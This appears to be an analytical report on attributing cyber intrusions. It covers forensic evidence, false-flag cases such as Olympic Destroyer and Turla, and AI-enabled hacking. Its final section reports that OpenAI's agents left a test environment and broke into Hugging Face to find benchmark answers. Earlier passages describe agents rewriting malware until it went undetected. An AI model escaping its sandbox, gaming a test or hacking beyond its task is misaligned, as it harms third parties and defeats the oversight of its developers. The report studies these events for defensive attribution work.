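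An intruder's methods include how they get in, move between machines, hide and take data away. These methods were part of the evidence in the SolarWinds campaign, which was discovered in December 2020. The intruders hid malware in an update to widely used IT-management software, then used legitimate credentials to stay unnoticed for months inside US agencies and large companies. Their patience, parts of their code and their choice of targets matched earlier campaigns by APT29, a Russian-backed group.

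Rani and colleagues rate an intruder's methods, choice of victim and malware code analysis as highly resistant to manipulation, because an intruder who changes them may spoil the operation. This rating seems too high for malware code, given how easily Turla deployed a Chinese program. It is more convincing when the analysis shows that the intruder had access to secret source code.

An intruder's methods narrow the list of suspects most when they require something few people have. The makers of Stuxnet, for example, would have needed to test it on centrifuges like Iran's, and Rid and Buchanan think no non-state group was likely to be able to do that. An intrusion at an AI developer rarely leaves such a clue, because an intruder with a valid key may need little else.

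### Targets, claims and payments

The information an intruder looks for can reveal who sent them. One spying operation's malware contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which are unlikely to interest someone stealing credit-card data. Choice of target is hard to forge because the forger has to spend time on victims they don't care about, and they may still reveal their real interests by the files they take.

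Targets are weaker evidence of who ordered an intrusion if the intruder works for several clients. Wild Neutron, a group that broke into Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter, also went after law firms, property companies, Bitcoin businesses and a jihadist forum. Researchers found no single interest that explained these targets and concluded that the group probably worked for hire.

Public claims of responsibility are very easy to fake, but inventing a history for the group behind them is harder. In April 2015 a group calling itself CyberCaliphate, supposedly supporters of Islamic State, attacked the French broadcaster TV5 Monde. There was no sign that the group had existed before December 2014, whereas real hacktivists usually have some history. The security firm FireEye also found that the website with the stolen data was in the same block of IP addresses as known Sofacy servers.

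Payments can link an intruder to a person or group even when nothing in the victim's network does. Investigators can sometimes trace a cryptocurrency ransom, or a payment for illicit services, to a wallet that a known group uses. Rani and colleagues consider this evidence slow and difficult to analyse, and rate its relevance as low because it often lacks a direct link to the culprit. A spy posing as an extortionist can write a ransom note in minutes, but may give themselves away by not seriously trying to collect the money.

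### Evidence from outside the victim's network

Evidence from intercepted calls, informants and a rival service's own files is harder to forge than anything in a log, because the forger would have to know about these sources and plant consistent false evidence in all of them. But an informant can lie, and officials who suspect someone is listening can stage a conversation.

Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade think signals intelligence agencies are best placed to attribute intrusions, because they can record traffic as it crosses the internet and go back to it later. But outsiders may not believe them, because the evidence is kept secret. Private observers each see only part of an operation. An internet provider may see the traffic but not the malware, and an antivirus company the reverse.

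Investigators can also learn from how intruders react to publicity. The Careto operators dismantled their operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report. After the security firm Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit in 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days, then resumed at a lower level. Rid and Buchanan suggest that a slow shutdown may mean a large bureaucracy had to approve it.

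The costs in this table are rough, and they assume an intruder who wants to implicate a particular group and not merely to hide.

| Evidence | Why it points to someone | Cost of forging | What forgers tend to get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses and servers | Groups reuse servers, and hosting companies keep records | Low | They connect without hiding their own address |
| Compiler and language marks | Programs can retain the programmer's settings, folders and words | Low | The marks contradict one another or serve no purpose |
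| Working hours | Staff keep regular hours | Low for a week, higher for months | They answer emergencies at night or take the wrong holidays |
| Code similarity | Few people have the source code | Low for a captured program, high for new code built on secret source code | The planted code does no work, or the rest of the program does not fit |
| Methods | Groups repeat what has worked | Medium, and falling | They return to old habits under pressure |
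| Payments | Somebody has to receive the money | Low for a ransom note, higher for a convincing money trail | They do not seriously try to collect |
| Choice of target | Targets reflect what the sponsor wants | High | They take the files they really want |
| Outside intelligence | It may capture the order itself | Very high | They overlook a source they did not know about |

The evidence that is easiest to forge also tends to arrive first. Rani and colleagues note that addresses, file signatures and similar indicators are often available almost immediately, but rate them low for resistance to manipulation. Evidence about methods and victims takes longer to assemble, so a minister who asks for a name on the first day will probably get one based on the most easily forged evidence.

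### Automated attribution

Software can compare a new intrusion with far more past cases than a human analyst can. Rani and colleagues hope it will also make attribution faster and less biased. Most of the systems they survey match malware, written reports or a list of the intruder's methods to the known group that fits best.

One approach is to list the techniques each group has used and calculate how closely a new intrusion matches each list. Suppose an intruder used four techniques. Group A's list has four techniques, three of which the intruder used, so a common measure called cosine similarity gives group A a score of 3 ÷ √(4 × 4), or 0.75. Group B's list also has four, but only two match, so it scores 0.5. This approach would pick group A, but group A would get the same score if the intruder had copied those three techniques to frame it.

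The data also cover few groups well. APTClass, one of the largest collections, has 17,513 malware samples from 275 groups, but only 53 of these groups have more than 50 samples each. Another dataset has 3,594 samples from 12 state-sponsored groups, and a third has 1,200 from five. Software trained on five groups will attribute every intrusion to one of them unless it has an option for groups outside its training data, as a system called NO-DOUBT does.

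The names attached to these samples come largely from security firms' reports, so software that reaches 95 per cent accuracy on them agrees with the firms 95 per cent of the time. Where a false flag fooled the firms, the software will learn to repeat their mistake, which will count as a correct answer.

Few of the methods in the survey address deliberate deception. Kim and colleagues tried to counter it in a system for mobile malware by comparing pairs of indicators as well as methods. *Big Game Hunting*, a paper on state malware, criticises an earlier technique that grouped programs by their authors' coding habits. State malware usually comes from a team whose members change over the years, so it may not show one author's habits. The technique also had no defence against disguised code or false flags. A more useful test of software meant for real cases would include planted evidence and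 groups new to the software, and would report accuracy on each separately.

### How AI blurs the traces

In 2016, Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade wrote that an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw immediately set an intruder apart from ordinary attackers. As recently as 2025, Lohn described hacktivists as generally less skilled and less well funded. Both descriptions helped investigators decide whether to suspect a state.

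Technical traces are much less helpful now, according to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got inside at least 14. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data.

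Criminals worked just as fast. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another intrusion, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage operated in much the same way. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Investigators who rely on matching code will find fewer matches if the code keeps changing.

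Anthropic concludes that skill no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation. Its cases show that some individuals have the skill such operations require, which is enough to invalidate the argument that only a state could have carried them out. The company selected its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such individuals are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an earlier analysis from the same company, also questions whether technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk an attacker poses.

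In the case most relevant to AI developers, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated aim of getting access to an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed. The same person had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies, and in one of those intrusions had tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the stolen data. If the AI companies had shared their evidence without knowing about the earlier intrusions, they might well have told their governments that Russia had launched a campaign against the AI industry.

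The evidence on the Chinese group that included two undergraduates is more ambiguous. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. Thirteen AI agents regularly collected public material, some of it from US military websites. From the United States, this looks like the work of an intelligence service, but Anthropic found that the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. The company calls the operation espionage but does not say that the Chinese government ordered it.

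AI also makes unrelated intruders look alike. Several of the operations used public frameworks for running AI agents, such as PentAGI, or tools derived from them. If a gang and an intelligence service use the same framework and model, many of their methods will come from the software rather than their own habits. Working hours are also less useful as evidence, because an agent can work while its operator sleeps.

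Stolen access keys create another false trail, since an AI provider's records will link the activity to the key's rightful owner. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed this traffic with the owners'. An innocent company could appear to have attacked an AI developer, even if nobody meant to frame it.

AI may also help with deliberate imitation. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who collected posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels to analyse and copy their style, and who also forged government documents. This case involved text, not malware, but a model that can imitate a writer can presumably also imitate a programmer whose code it has seen. Investigators should now give less weight to similar style and relatively more to shared source code that has never leaked.

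### What AI leaves behind

Anthropic argues that the main difference between criminal and state hackers is now their intent. If so, a government will struggle to identify the culprit first and infer the intent from that. But intent also leaves evidence. In the cases Anthropic studied, people still chose most of the targets, reviewed what their agents had stolen and decided how to profit from it. They also had to store the data somewhere and, if they were criminals, find a way to get paid.

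People who use AI agents still make careless mistakes. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used ten cloud servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for credentials, yet exposed the address of one of those servers and several tokens for Telegram accounts. The same person ran a shop for stolen payment cards, which would have given investigators a motive and payments to trace.

AI providers can supply evidence about an intruder who uses their models. Anthropic learned that one of the Chinese students was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a security company, which the victims' logs would be unlikely to reveal. Providers can also help match stolen credentials between companies. But this evidence isn't available if the intruder runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines.

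Investigators can also use AI to read logs, compare malware and search old reports for similar cases. This should help most with large volumes of routine evidence, and it may turn up a reused password or server that a tired analyst would miss. It cannot recover signs of an intruder's habits that the intruder's own AI has removed. As forensic traces lose value, attributions will depend more on intercepted communications and informants.

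## How Olympic Destroyer and other false flags were exposed

The best-documented false flag in computer security dates from 9 February 2018, when malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Wi-Fi failed for reporters, display screens went dark and the Games' website went down. Many visitors could not print their tickets, so some seats stayed empty. The malware also stopped gates and lifts at several ski resorts. The organisers restored their systems within several hours, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

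The intruders had started on 22 December by sending deceptive emails to officials, according to SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018). Their malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords from each machine it infected, used them to spread across the network, and wiped files. The intruders made few mistakes, so outside researchers had to rely heavily on the malware's code.

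### Three countries in five days

Researchers soon had evidence pointing to North Korea, China and Russia. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research arm, reviewed the evidence later that month.

The North Korean suspect was the Lazarus Group, particularly its offshoot Bluenoroff, which had attacked a bank in Bangladesh. Bluenoroff's malware included a file called evtchk.bat, and Olympic Destroyer looked for one called evtchk.txt. Both programs also wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, a method Talos had seen nowhere else. Talos considered the wiping method the better clue, but noted that the defence company BAE Systems had already published both details, so anyone could have copied them.

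The case against China came from Intezer, a firm that compares malware code. It found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a group that researchers link to China. But APT3 had based its tool on Mimikatz, a free, publicly available program that Olympic Destroyer's developers had probably used too. Talos had no innocent explanation for Intezer's other finding, a function for generating encryption keys that, as far as Intezer knew, only APT10, another group linked to China, had ever used.

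Talos pointed out similarities to NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in June 2017 and that the UK blamed on Russian military intelligence in February 2018. Both programs spread through the same Windows administration tools, contained code derived from Mimikatz, and passed stolen passwords to their main module in the same way. Olympic Destroyer also contained pieces of a published exploit that NotPetya had used, but it never ran them. Talos thought the author had probably left them as a trap for analysts, though they could have been remnants of an abandoned feature.

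Russia later turned out to be responsible, but in February 2018 the resemblance to NotPetya was one weak clue among several. The fake clues gave Talos a reason to distrust the real ones, so planted evidence can protect a culprit even if nobody believes it.

The first published warning came from Recorded Future on 14 February, five days after the attack. *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) added the firm's own finding of some small code similarities to Lazarus malware. The firm argued that analysts who accept a few shared functions as evidence can build a plausible story about any of the three countries. It named no culprit and suggested that the conflicting overlaps might be a false flag.

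### The match that looked like proof

The day before, Kaspersky had found what looked like much better evidence against North Korea in a part of the program called the Rich header.

Programmers usually write a Windows program in several pieces, which a tool called a linker combines into one file. Microsoft's linker also adds a short, lightly encrypted list of the tools that produced the pieces. Each entry gives a tool, its version and the number of pieces it made. A program with three C++ source files, for example, has a count of three in its C++ compiler entry. Microsoft has never documented the list, which researchers call the Rich header because the word "Rich" marks its end.

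Two unrelated programs are unlikely to have the same tools, versions and counts. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in Bluenoroff's malware, and Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) reports that no other file known to the company, clean or malicious, matched it. Kaspersky also knew of nobody who had used this evidence for attribution before, so a forger had no obvious reason to think of it. Vitaly Kamluk, who led the company's research in Asia, compared the header to someone else's DNA left at a crime scene.

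Kaspersky's accounts of its reaction differ slightly. According to its press release, the researchers reached a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible and later revisited it. Its technical report, *The devil’s in the Rich header*, describes the match as seeming "too good to be true" from the start. Either way, the company did not publicly blame North Korea and kept investigating.

Its analysts had administrator access to an infected server at a hotel in Pyeongchang county. The evidence there did not fit Lazarus's usual methods, and they could not see a motive for Lazarus. They then checked whether the header matched the program that contained it.

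The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software. That was correct for the Bluenoroff program. But the Olympic Destroyer component referred to a Windows library that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it began with start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. A header written by Microsoft's linker would have listed the 2010 tools and left out old pieces that the component did not contain. The analysts also reconstructed the component's source code and built it with Visual Studio 2010, which produced a completely different header.

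Kaspersky concluded that someone had deliberately copied the header from Bluenoroff's malware. An exact copy of a rare header could hardly get into the wrong program by accident, so the match that had been so persuasive was now evidence of forgery.

The analysts also found a version of the component without the forgery. Someone in France had uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its timestamp gave a build time of 10:42 GMT, less than two hours after the malware struck the Pyeongchang hotels. The authors had removed a 60-minute delay before the computers shut down. The header looked genuine and, according to Kaspersky, they were in a hurry and forgot to fake it. The timestamp could be false, but the genuine header is useful evidence no matter when they built the file.

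### From a forged link to a named culprit

Kaspersky had shown that the strongest link to North Korea was forged, but not who forged it. In theory, Lazarus could still have done it, since a group could plant a bad copy of its own fingerprint to make investigators dismiss the real evidence against it, but nobody had any sign that this had happened.

Kaspersky said the question of who was responsible remained open. It noted that the attackers had used the privacy service NordVPN and the hosting company MonoVM, both of which the Russian-speaking group Sofacy had used before. This was weak evidence, because both companies sell to the public. It also pointed to the right intelligence agency but the wrong unit. The UK government's *Profile* (2025), a paper on Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, identifies Sofacy, also known as APT28, as the agency's Unit 26165 and attributes Olympic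 Destroyer to Unit 74455.

On 25 February the Washington Post had already reported that, according to anonymous US intelligence officials, the GRU had hacked several hundred Olympic computers and used North Korean internet addresses, among other tricks, to shift the blame. The South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* reports that the South Korean organisers acknowledged the attack but would not say whether Russia was responsible.

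Outsiders could not check this because the evidence was classified, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Russians Hacked the Olympics* (2018). He also doubted the motive suggested in the article, revenge for Russia's ban from the Games over doping. He thought someone trying to blame North Korea more likely wanted to disrupt relations between the two Koreas and the United States, but added that he didn't know.

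The formal accusation took much longer. On 15 October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455, and prosecutors announced the charges four days later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) gives the doping ban as the motive. It alleges that Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin developed parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya, and that three others prepared or took part in deceptive email campaigns against people and organisations connected with the Games.

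On the day of the announcement, the UK also blamed Unit 74455. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) put the probability that the unit was responsible at 95 per cent or more and said it had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers.

The indictment is only an accusation, and the British statement gives little of the evidence behind it. The two governments' accounts are also not fully independent, since the US Department of Justice thanked UK intelligence services for their help. The attribution is still strong. Investigators could hardly have learned from the malware alone which officer wrote which part, which suggests that they had other sources. The claim that the same two men worked on NotPetya would also explain the similarities that Talos had found more than two years earlier, when it did not know who was responsible.

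| Date | Event | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2018 | Kaspersky finds the matching header | 4 |
| 14 February 2018 | Recorded Future publicly raises the possibility of a false flag | 5 |
| 25 February 2018 | The Washington Post reports that US officials blame the GRU | 16 |
| 9 March 2018 | Kaspersky's press release announces that the header is a forgery | 28 |
| 15 October 2020 | A US grand jury indicts six GRU officers | 979 |
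| 19 October 2020 | The US announces the charges and the UK blames the same unit | 983 |

US officials named Russia twelve days before Kaspersky announced its proof of the forgery. They presumably did not need to disprove the false flag first, because evidence from inside the GRU's operation would have been enough.

### What a government would have believed in the first week

Suppose South Korea had needed to decide on a response by 16 February. North Korea was an obvious suspect, and experts blamed it most readily, according to *Kaspersky*, Dark Reading's report on the firm's findings. South Korea's own analysts might have found the North Korean addresses, the file name, the wiping routine and perhaps the header. An official who counted these as four separate pieces of evidence would have been nearly certain of the wrong culprit. They were not independent, because one forger could have planted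 all four.

A more careful official who had read Recorded Future's analysis would probably have concluded that nobody yet knew who was responsible. That was the best answer the public evidence allowed, but it would have been hard to defend to a minister who had just watched the country's opening ceremony go wrong. The United States may have known more by then. In that case, South Korea could have avoided the mistake only if the Americans had shared what they knew and the South Koreans had believed it.

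It isn't clear whether the GRU wanted anyone to act against North Korea, but the effort it put into the header suggests that it wanted investigators to blame Lazarus in particular. The Chinese clues fit better with an attempt to cause general confusion, although some may have been included by accident with Mimikatz. Confusion would also have been useful because, as Talos warned, an accused country can defend itself by citing honest researchers who blamed someone else.

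### A false name at TV5Monde

The attackers who took about a dozen channels of the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air on 8 April 2015 used a simpler deception, calling themselves CyberCaliphate. They posted "Je Suis IS" on the station's website and used its Facebook page to publish threats and what they claimed were identity documents of French soldiers' relatives. The slogan parodied "Je suis Charlie", which millions had adopted after gunmen murdered staff of the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris that January.

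Many people believed the claim at first. *Islamic State hacks French TV station's broadcasts, websites* (2015), a news report from the next day, names the group as the attacker in its headline, but its text attributes the attack only to people "claiming allegiance" to the group. SecurityWeek reported that French authorities called the attack a likely "terrorist act".

Suspicion shifted to Russia in June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Pegged for ‘Cyber Caliphate’ Attack on TV5Monde* reported that the French magazine L'Express had linked the attack to Sofacy and that the security firms Trend Micro and FireEye supported the link. Investigators reportedly found that someone had typed the code on a Cyrillic keyboard during office hours in Moscow and St Petersburg. According to The Washington Times (2015), the Paris prosecutor's office said it was "focusing on the Russian angle". Russia denied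 involvement, and the station's chief executive, Yves Bigot, said he had no idea why Russians would attack it.

The keyboard and the office hours were weak evidence because both are easy to fake. FireEye's link between the group's website and Sofacy's servers was somewhat stronger evidence.

Trend Micro, more cautious than the headlines, set out three possibilities in an assessment reprinted in The Social Media Monthly's *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate*. Sofacy and a separate group of activists might have broken into the station independently. Sofacy might have passed information to Islamist hackers, which Trend Micro thought highly unlikely because Sofacy had been spying on Islamic extremists. Or Sofacy might have done everything and invented the activists, though such a public attack would have been very out of character. An analyst who finds a spy's malware on a wrecked network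 has to consider the first possibility in particular, because someone else may have done the damage.

Later evidence favoured the third explanation. In 2016 Bigot told the BBC that the intruders had first entered the network on 23 January 2015, more than ten weeks before the attack, and had come within hours of destroying the station for good (Infosecurity Magazine's *TVMonde Attack Linked to Russian Hackers, Not ISIS*). That was a lot of preparation for activists whose name had first appeared the month before the break-in. In October 2018 the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* listed CyberCaliphate among the names associated with the GRU. France did not officially blame the GRU until 29 April 2025, ten years after the attack, in the Foreign Ministry's *Russia* (2025). The ministry said the aim had been to "create panic in France", according to A2 News' *France accuses Russian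 military intelligence of cyberattacks*.

For about two months, the public and apparently the authorities believed the invented activists were real. The deception required little more than a name and some slogans, which a recent atrocity made believable.

### Turla inside other spies' servers

The Russian group Turla once installed Chinese malware to distract a victim's investigators, and it has also worked through servers belonging to other countries' spies. France attributes Turla's activity to a unit of the FSB, most recently in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026).

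The security firm Symantec described the first known example in June 2019. Crambus, a group also known as OilRig or APT34, had been inside the network of a Middle Eastern organisation since at least November 2017. On 12 January 2018, a Crambus server sent a password-stealing tool to a computer on that network. An investigator would normally have attributed the theft to Crambus, which other researchers link to Iran.

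The tool revealed Turla's involvement. Symantec's *Waterbug* (another name for Turla) explains that it was a heavily modified version of Mimikatz, disguised with a custom packer, software that hides a program's contents. Symantec had seen that packer only in Turla's malware. It had seen this version of Mimikatz in just one other attack, in 2017, when a known Turla tool had installed it. Another Turla tool had appeared on the same computer the day before the theft.

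Symantec was not sure why Turla had done this. If Turla wanted to frame Crambus, it was strange that it also attacked other machines on the same network from its own servers. Turla might have found Crambus already inside and used the existing access, or it might have come across Crambus by chance and decided to cause confusion.

In October 2019 the NSA (2019), the US signals intelligence agency, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an advisory on the extent of the takeover. Turla, a Russian group, had broken into the Iranian group's servers and copied its files, including lists of current victims, passwords and the code needed to build some of its tools. Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019) reported that the Russians could then make their own "Iranian" hacking tools. Even a match with secret source code can therefore mislead investigators if someone has stolen the code.

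The advisory also revised an earlier account of two tools, Neuron and Nautilus. In late 2017 and early 2018, the British agency had described Turla's use of them, but further analysis showed that the tools were very likely Iranian. An investigator who had taken them for Turla's own could have made the opposite mistake and blamed Russia for an Iranian intrusion.

Investigators uncovered the overlap by comparing many victims. On some machines, someone using an address linked to Iranian hackers had installed a tool, and Turla's servers had later connected to it. Turla had also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for Iranian backdoors, programs that give an intruder a way back in. The scanning suggested that the Russians and Iranians were not working together, because a partner could have asked for a list, although the connections alone could have meant that they were. The agencies concluded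 that the Iranians almost certainly knew nothing about Turla's use of their tools.

Turla later did the same to a group based in Pakistan. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network operator Lumen, reported in December 2024 that Turla had got into 33 of the group's command servers over two years and had also reached the operators' workstations. Turla used the servers to install its malware on Afghan government networks that the Pakistani group had already broken into.

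Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024), published alongside it, adds that the victims included Afghanistan's foreign ministry and intelligence directorate. Turla sometimes gave its malicious files the same names as the Pakistani group's and launched them through the same legitimate Windows program, which Microsoft says may have been an attempt to impersonate the group. Even so, Microsoft judges that Turla, which used the tools and servers of at least six other groups in seven years, did so only to spy, which would make any misdirection at most a side benefit.

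Black Lotus Labs found Turla by watching traffic between servers. Eleven of the Pakistani group's servers were communicating with three machines rented from a hosting company the group had not been known to use. Microsoft confirmed that all three belonged to Turla. On 4 May 2023, an IP address in Pakistan was connected to one of Turla's machines for about two hours while also logged in to one of the Pakistani group's command servers, which suggested that Turla had infected the computer of one of the group's operators.

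### Which disguise is hardest to see through

A false name is the easiest false flag to expose, because an investigator can ignore it and examine the intrusion as though nobody had claimed it. Forged code is harder to expose, but the forger has to make it consistent with everything around it. Hijacked infrastructure leaves genuine traces, because the servers and malware do belong to the Pakistani group, and that group did break in. Kaspersky's check on the header would have found nothing wrong with a real Pakistani tool.

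| Disguise | Case | What gave it away | Time until public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| False name | TV5Monde, 2015 | Links to Sofacy's servers and working habits | 2 months |
| Forged code | Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | A header that did not fit its program | 28 days |
| Hijacked infrastructure | Turla and the Iranian group | Turla's own tool, sent from an Iranian group's server | 17 months |
| Hijacked infrastructure | Turla and the Pakistani group | Traffic between the group's servers and Turla's | 2 years |

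These times are only a rough guide to difficulty. Researchers around the world examined Olympic Destroyer at once, while few people were looking at the Afghan foreign ministry's network. Black Lotus Labs and Microsoft may also have watched Turla for some time before they published.

The way hijacking works still suggests that it is the hardest to detect. In all four rows something from the real culprit was visible, and Turla exposed itself partly by adding its own tools. A more patient intruder could use only the other group's malware and take only what that group had already stolen. Turla may have done this in India, where it mostly stayed on the Pakistani group's servers and collected stolen military and defence files from there. Black Lotus Labs could not tell whether Turla had also sent commands through the Pakistani malware. In that case an Indian victim could have examined all its own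 machines and found only Pakistani traces.

Hijacking is limited in its use because the intruder must first break into a group of hackers and can then reach only the victims that group chose. Microsoft adds that if the group is careless, it may set off alarms that expose the intruder as well.

An AI developer that finds a criminal gang's malware on its training cluster should not assume that only criminals have been there. Black Lotus Labs recommends taking every compromise equally seriously, because Turla has used both criminal and state malware. If the malware belongs to a rival state's intelligence service, that service probably did get in, but somebody else may have used its foothold to take the weights. The developer's own logs may not show who was responsible, so it may need to ask network operators where the intruder's servers were sending data.

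### The false flags nobody has found

These deceptions are all known because they eventually failed. If a false flag succeeds completely, investigators record it as an ordinary attribution to the wrong group. The known cases therefore cannot show how often deception works. Four exposed false flags would mean a success rate of 20 per cent if states had attempted five, but 92 per cent if they had attempted fifty.

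The known cases probably also make forgers look clumsier than they are. Kaspersky caught people who copied a header without checking that it matched the program. A forger who has read Kaspersky's report can avoid that mistake by building the program with the right version of Visual Studio or by writing a header that matches. Researchers are also more likely to expose a false flag in a famous attack, because more of them study it, than in a quiet intrusion at a company that doesn't share its logs.

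Governments have blamed Russian services for all four of these operations, but that does not show that Russia is responsible for most false flags. Western firms and agencies conducted nearly all of the investigations, and they may look harder at Russia than at their own side. When Reuters covered the Iranian case, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, declined to comment on Western operations.

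It is doubtful that many false flags fool everyone permanently, because intelligence services have sources that a forger may not know about and researchers return to old cases, as the British agency did with Neuron and Nautilus. But the CyberCaliphate deception lasted two months, which would have been long enough for a government to retaliate against the wrong enemy. These cases also don't show how often investigators make mistakes without being deceived. In 1998, for example, some US officials suspected Iraq of the Solar Sunrise intrusions, which teenagers had carried out.

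Exercises could give a better estimate. One team would break into a test network and plant evidence against another group, and investigators who did not know the answer would try to name the culprit. The organisers could then count the investigators' failures as well as their successes. The estimate would probably be too optimistic, though, because participants expect a trick.

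## Tracing an AI agent in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Unlike the people who built Olympic Destroyer, who knew what they had done and tried to hide it, OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until more than a week after the break-in began. Nobody was trying to frame anyone, and Hugging Face had detailed records of the attack, but it could not name a culprit until OpenAI got in touch.

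### From break-in to admission

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes what happened next. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Staff linked it to an internal test of how well models can hack, but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files that their agents had stored with another company, and they contacted Hugging Face again to ask it to replace the credentials. That day OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind the intrusion, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable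 unreleased one.

The models had left the environment in which OpenAI was testing them and had gone looking for the answers to the test.

Accounts differ on when the companies first spoke. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters report in which four people, including Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, put the first contact on 20 July. They may not have known about the customer enquiry three days earlier, or may not have counted it as contact. Reuters also cites four people as saying that OpenAI often runs many tests at once, which can make it hard for employees to monitor everything.

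In its July statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This fairly describes the activity on its own network, but by then Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents in a test but decided that they did not need to stop it. So some people at OpenAI knew in June that its agents were misbehaving, yet in July the company approached Hugging Face as a possible victim.

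### An intruder that resembled a skilled team

Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of about one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. It starts two days before the break-in because it includes preparations on other people's machines.

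Only the agent's pace was unusual. Hugging Face wrote that it "followed a standard escalation shape", in which an intruder looks around, secures a foothold, sets up a way to send commands and then moves on to other systems. The agent also worked from third parties' machines and encrypted much of what it sent, and investigators had to separate its decoy activity from the real damage. An analyst who read about these methods without seeing the timestamps would probably have suspected an experienced human team. A model that learned about hacking from human writing will presumably tend to hack as people do.

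Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that sources told Bloomberg the models carried out the attack in hours, while a human hacker would have needed weeks. The timeline shows days of activity, so the sources may have been counting only the break-in. Either way, an investigator who estimated the team's size from the amount of work done would have imagined a large, well-funded group.

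Hugging Face recognised within days that the intruder was an AI agent. It had seen many thousands of actions spread across many short-lived computing environments, apparently run by a framework built for security research. But this did not show who was using the agent, since almost any suspect could have used one.

The intruder's choice of target was more puzzling. Wolf told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets rather than looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two benchmarks of how well AI models can hack.

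This was decent evidence that the intruder was not a criminal, but it did little to rule out an intelligence service, which might well want a collection of software flaws and ways to exploit them. Targets usually reflect what a sponsor wants, but these reflected only the task the agents were working on. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, described the attack as "almost entirely self-directed" in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. As far as anyone could tell, nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

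### What Hugging Face suspected

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face suggested that the agent might have run on a jailbroken commercial model (one tricked into ignoring its safeguards) or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both possibilities suggest an attacker who chose a model and directed it at Hugging Face. The agent turned out to run on a developer's own models, with their safeguards deliberately reduced for a test. Hugging Face did not mention this possibility, and few investigators would have considered it in mid-July.

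Hugging Face may have suspected a frontier lab, a developer of the most advanced models, before OpenAI's admission. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote afterwards that the agent's sophistication had led the company to suspect one, as Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Delangue already knew by then that the agent was OpenAI's, so it is hard to tell how strong the suspicion had been.

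His reasoning was sensible in July, when few organisations had a model that could do this. But a customer or a thief can also use a frontier lab's model, and China has frontier labs as well as the United States. Experts told Axios that month that open models, particularly Chinese ones, would be able to repeat the attack within months, after which a sophisticated agent could belong to almost anyone.

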